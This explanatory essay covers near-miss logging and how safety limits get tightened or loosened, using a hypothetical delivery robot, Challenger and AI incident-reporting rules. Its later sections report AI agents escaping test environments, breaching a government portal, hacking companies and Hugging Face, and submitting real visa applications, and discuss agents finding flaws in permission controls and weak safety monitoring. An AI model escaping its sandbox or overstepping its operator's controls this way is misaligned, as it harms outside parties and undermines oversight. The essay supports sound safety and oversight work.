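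The effect also appears outside spaceflight. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 business students and people interested in risk imagined they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past near misses, one heard of a near miss the year before, and one heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of a near miss bought less flood insurance, and some bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. This was true of both risk experts and the general public.

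The description of a near miss can change how people respond to it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people told of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than either people told nothing or people told of a near miss with obvious bad consequences.

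A log entry that reads "0.31 m, no contact" makes it easy to see the near miss as evidence of resilience. The operator could add who moved out of the way and whether the robot could have stopped if they hadn't. Every entry should have the same fields, because describing only some passes as narrow escapes would introduce its own bias.

Managers also influence whether staff recognize a near miss. A study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the project's importance, Design World reports.

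### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Gas had also damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles returned safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described in an appendix to its report how NASA had cited the damage as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. NASA therefore claimed a safety factor of three.

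Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". If engineers design a bridge to carry a certain load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. The bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. The O-rings weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint and had no good reason to rule out deeper erosion on the next flight.

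A robot operator could make the same mistake. Suppose the designers intended the robot to stay at least 0.50 m from everyone. If it passes someone at 0.35 m, it has used only 30% of that distance, which the operator might take as a safety factor of about three. By Feynman's reasoning, the 33 passes under 0.50 m show that the robot isn't working as designed, and the operator should find out why before relying on the remaining distance.

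The commission also found that, before the launch, managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, where they saw no clear pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer showed damage, while every colder launch did. Challenger launched at about 36°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, quoted in Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To*, describes how a deviation becomes normal for an organization when people repeat it without a catastrophe.

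### Drift toward the harm boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how operations can become more dangerous without anyone choosing to take more risk. He described work as bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers steer away from financial failure by asking for more output, and workers steer away from overwork by finding easier methods. Both pressures push the work toward accidents. Overlapping safeguards make this drift harder to notice, because weakening one of them usually has no visible effect.

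Rasmussen's model has no units, but a near-miss log can supply them. Suppose engineers keep adjusting the robot to deliver faster, and each quarter it passes people 1 cm closer. If the curve fitted to the log still applies, the counts would change as follows:

| Time since the first log (invented data) | Trips under 0.80 m, per 10,000 | Under 0.50 m | Under 0.35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 33 | 9 |
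| 1 quarter | 435 | 36 | 10 |
| 1 year | 558 | 46 | 13 |
| 2 years | 779 | 64 | 18 |

Each quarter's change from the previous quarter is small enough to be chance, but after a year the increase in the number of clearances under 0.80 m is unmistakable when compared with the original log. The operator should therefore keep the first log as a permanent baseline. The operator should also track deliveries per hour, since rising output and shrinking clearances together would suggest the kind of pressure that Rasmussen described.

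Drift can also affect the people who review warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (tasks in which its models learn by trial and error) faster than its systems could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. During a freeze of about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of its production environments and reinstated them only after fixing them. An operator can check for this problem by logging each dismissed warning and having someone else review a random sample.

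### A written decision rule

A rule written in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news or to loosen a limit whenever deliveries fall behind. The robot's operator might use this one, where a serious event means a contact or a failure to stop when the limit acts:

| Decision | Rule for the robot (invented) |
|---|---|
| When to tighten | After one serious event, widen the limit from 0.35 m to 0.50 m the same day |
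| When to loosen | Return to 0.35 m only after fixing the cause and completing 30,000 trips without a serious event |
| How many changes to make | Loosen one limit at a time |
| What to test | Replay the proposed limit on every recorded serious event and on the nine closest passes |
| When to review | Every six months, and whenever the model, routes or hardware change |

A single event can be strong enough evidence to justify tightening the limit. On the earlier estimates, the 0.35 m limit should leave about 2.5 contacts per million trips. If that were correct, the chance of any contact in 10,000 trips would be only 2.5%, so a single contact is a reason to doubt the calculation. Tightening by mistake would also lose fairly few deliveries. The wider limit loses 0.3 deliveries an hour, or about 450 over 30,000 trips.

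The drawback is that a large fleet would have to tighten its limit often. A fleet making a million trips a year would have a 92% chance of at least one contact even if the calculation were right. Its operator could investigate every contact but keep the tighter limit only in the conditions that caused the contact, such as wet pavement.

Loosening a limit requires much more data than tightening it, because a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 30,000 trips without a serious event put the 95% upper bound on the event rate at 1 in 10,000. An algorithm that loosens the limit slightly after each quiet trip does not require this much data before making a change.

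After each event, the operator should also have to find and fix a cause before starting a new count. A robot with a true rate of 1 event in 10,000 trips has only a 5% chance of completing a given set of 30,000 trips without an event. But if the count simply restarts after every event, the robot will eventually pass, after about 190,000 trips on average. A fleet making a million trips a year would reach that number in about ten weeks.

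Changing one limit at a time shows what each change did. If the operator shortens the distance limit and slows the robot in the same week, and close passes stay level, the slower speed may be offsetting the effect of the shorter limit. A randomized trial can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of old and new settings. In an emergency, it makes sense to tighten several limits at once and then loosen them one by one.

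Replaying past events can show which ones a looser limit would miss. On the fitted curve, a limit at 0.30 m would act on only about six of the nine closest passes, and staff could look at the other three before deciding. But a limit that catches every past event may still miss a new kind of event, especially if someone chose it to fit the past ones. The operator can hold back some events when choosing the limit and use them only for the final test.

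A review date matters most for a limit that seems to cause no trouble. Nobody complains about an inert limit, so without a date it could stay in place for years while people rely on it. The rule should also specify what happens if the review is missed. For a recently loosened limit, returning to the tighter setting is the safer default, because it gives staff who want the looser setting a reason to hold the review.

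### Error budgets

Software companies use a similar rule to decide how much unreliability to accept. An **error budget** is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), engineers at Google calculate it by subtracting the reliability target from 100%. A service with a 99.9% target and a million requests a month can fail on 1,000 of them. Developers may release new features until they use up the budget, and then they have to stop and make the service more reliable.

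Some engineers see a budget that is never spent as a sign that a team is working to a tighter target than its users need, and could release features faster or spend less on preventing failures. Unusually high reliability can also cause trouble. Google's Chubby, a service that coordinates other software, failed so rarely that other teams built systems that couldn't cope without it. If Chubby went a quarter without using its budget, Google's engineers briefly shut it down on purpose.

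The argument for loosening a limit when failures stay under budget works for software because failed requests are common and usually cause little harm. A team that expected 1,000 failures and had 10 has learned a lot. By contrast, a robot that exactly met its budget of 2.5 contacts per million trips would still have a 97.5% chance of making no contact in 10,000 trips, so its team would learn little from seeing none. A contact budget would also let the operator accept injuries to pedestrians in exchange for deliveries.

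A budget for interventions is more useful. With a 0.35 m limit, the operator expects about 9 stops in 10,000 trips. If that rate still held, the chance of seeing no stops would be about 1 in 8,000, so a count of zero would suggest that something had changed. The robot might have improved, the streets might be emptier, or a sensor might have failed. The operator should find out which before moving the limit, and can test the sensor by pushing a dummy into the robot's path.

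### Why a new model needs a new log

A new model may pass closer to people or plan routes the old one never used, so the count toward the 30,000 trips required for loosening should restart with each new model.

This matters even more for AI agents, since a limit may have held only because the agent couldn't get around it. In October 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

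If a model has a clean record mainly because its capability is limited, a more capable model may not keep that record. Suppose an agent stays within a permission rule for 50,000 tasks because it never finds a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. Its successor might find the flaw on the first day. The 50,000 tasks would have given almost no warning of this and made the rule look stronger than it was.

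The old log is still worth keeping. The harm boundary hasn't moved, the past serious events are still useful tests, and the operator can check the new model against the old near-miss rates. If the new model behaves like the old one, about 80 of its first 2,000 trips should have clearances under 0.80 m. If it comes that close twice as often, the count would be about 160, a clear difference. But the count under 0.35 m would rise only from about 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. A quick comparison can show that a new model is worse in ordinary passes, but it can't show that the most dangerous passes are as rare as before.

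### Who may approve a change

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold, but the company's managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so McDonald's boss signed it instead, according to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*. Requiring a signature was a weak safeguard if a manager could get it from someone else.

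For the robot, any member of staff should be able to tighten a limit immediately. Loosening it should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for delivery numbers, and a refusal should stand until there is new evidence. This person might always refuse, because they would be blamed for an accident but not for lost deliveries. One remedy is to require written reasons for refusing a change that meets all the stated conditions. Permanently dismissing a type of warning has much the same effect as loosening a limit, so it should need the same approval. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

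The harder question is who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to do so. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A regulator could similarly set a maximum contact rate for sidewalk robots, after consulting the people who use the sidewalks, and let the operator choose the distance that meets it.

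Koessler and colleagues say that deciding on an acceptable risk in advance can prevent motivated reasoning later, but they warn that companies may respond with artificially low risk estimates. The robot's contact estimate ranged from roughly 3 to 200 in a million, so an operator could meet almost any target in that range by choosing a convenient curve. This is why Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions about AI without determining them.

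### What developers have to report

An outside body can check these decisions only if it sees the evidence, and AI developers still choose whether to disclose most of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

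Voluntary disclosure can be slow. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI discovered its agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

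Several laws now require reports, but only for severe events:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours |
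| The EU's AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the US state definition. California officials said that even the hack of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did report the hack to EU authorities, who judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether EU law required a report.

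Several proposals in 2026 would have widened these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious ones and rules on what data developers must keep. In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent seriously overstepping its operator's controls, but did not become such an incident (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

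### The case for and against reporting near misses

The best argument for sharing near misses is that one company's report can help another find the same problem. Anthropic began the July 2026 search that uncovered its three incidents because OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. A regulator with reports from many developers could also see which safeguards keep failing, long before any one company had enough cases to notice.

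To avoid producing too many reports to read, the operator could grade close passes by severity, as is done with flight data. It could report only totals for ordinary close passes, along with the number of trips, and write individual reports for passes closer than 0.35 m or those in which a safeguard failed.

Developers and regulators also disagree about what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't. Hoefer describes a Claude model that was practicing on a copy of a US government form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website. None were processed, so this looks like a near miss by that definition. It looks more like a full incident under the October guidance, because the agent crossed a boundary its operator had set. Totals from different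 companies won't be comparable until there is a common definition.

A more serious problem is that reporting can give companies a reason to record less. A candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that the RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

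Comparing companies by how many near misses they detect would make this worse. Suppose company A has 10 near misses and detects 9, while company B has 20 and detects 6. Company B would look safer, and company A could improve its ranking by switching off some of its monitors.

One response is a **safe harbor**, which protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. GovAI recommends piloting one, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a version that would shield developers from liability arising from their participation. US aviation has long had something similar. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. That protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A safe harbor for AI developers would need similar exceptions, or a company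 could use a report to escape responsibility for harm it caused.

A regulator can also test whether a company is recording its near misses. Inspectors could stage 20 close passes between the robot and a dummy without telling the staff who keep the log. If only 12 appeared in the log, the staff would be recording about 60% of such passes, and inspectors could estimate that the 9 logged clearances under 0.35 m represent about 15 actual ones. A company would have less to gain from failing to record close passes if it knew inspectors would make this correction.
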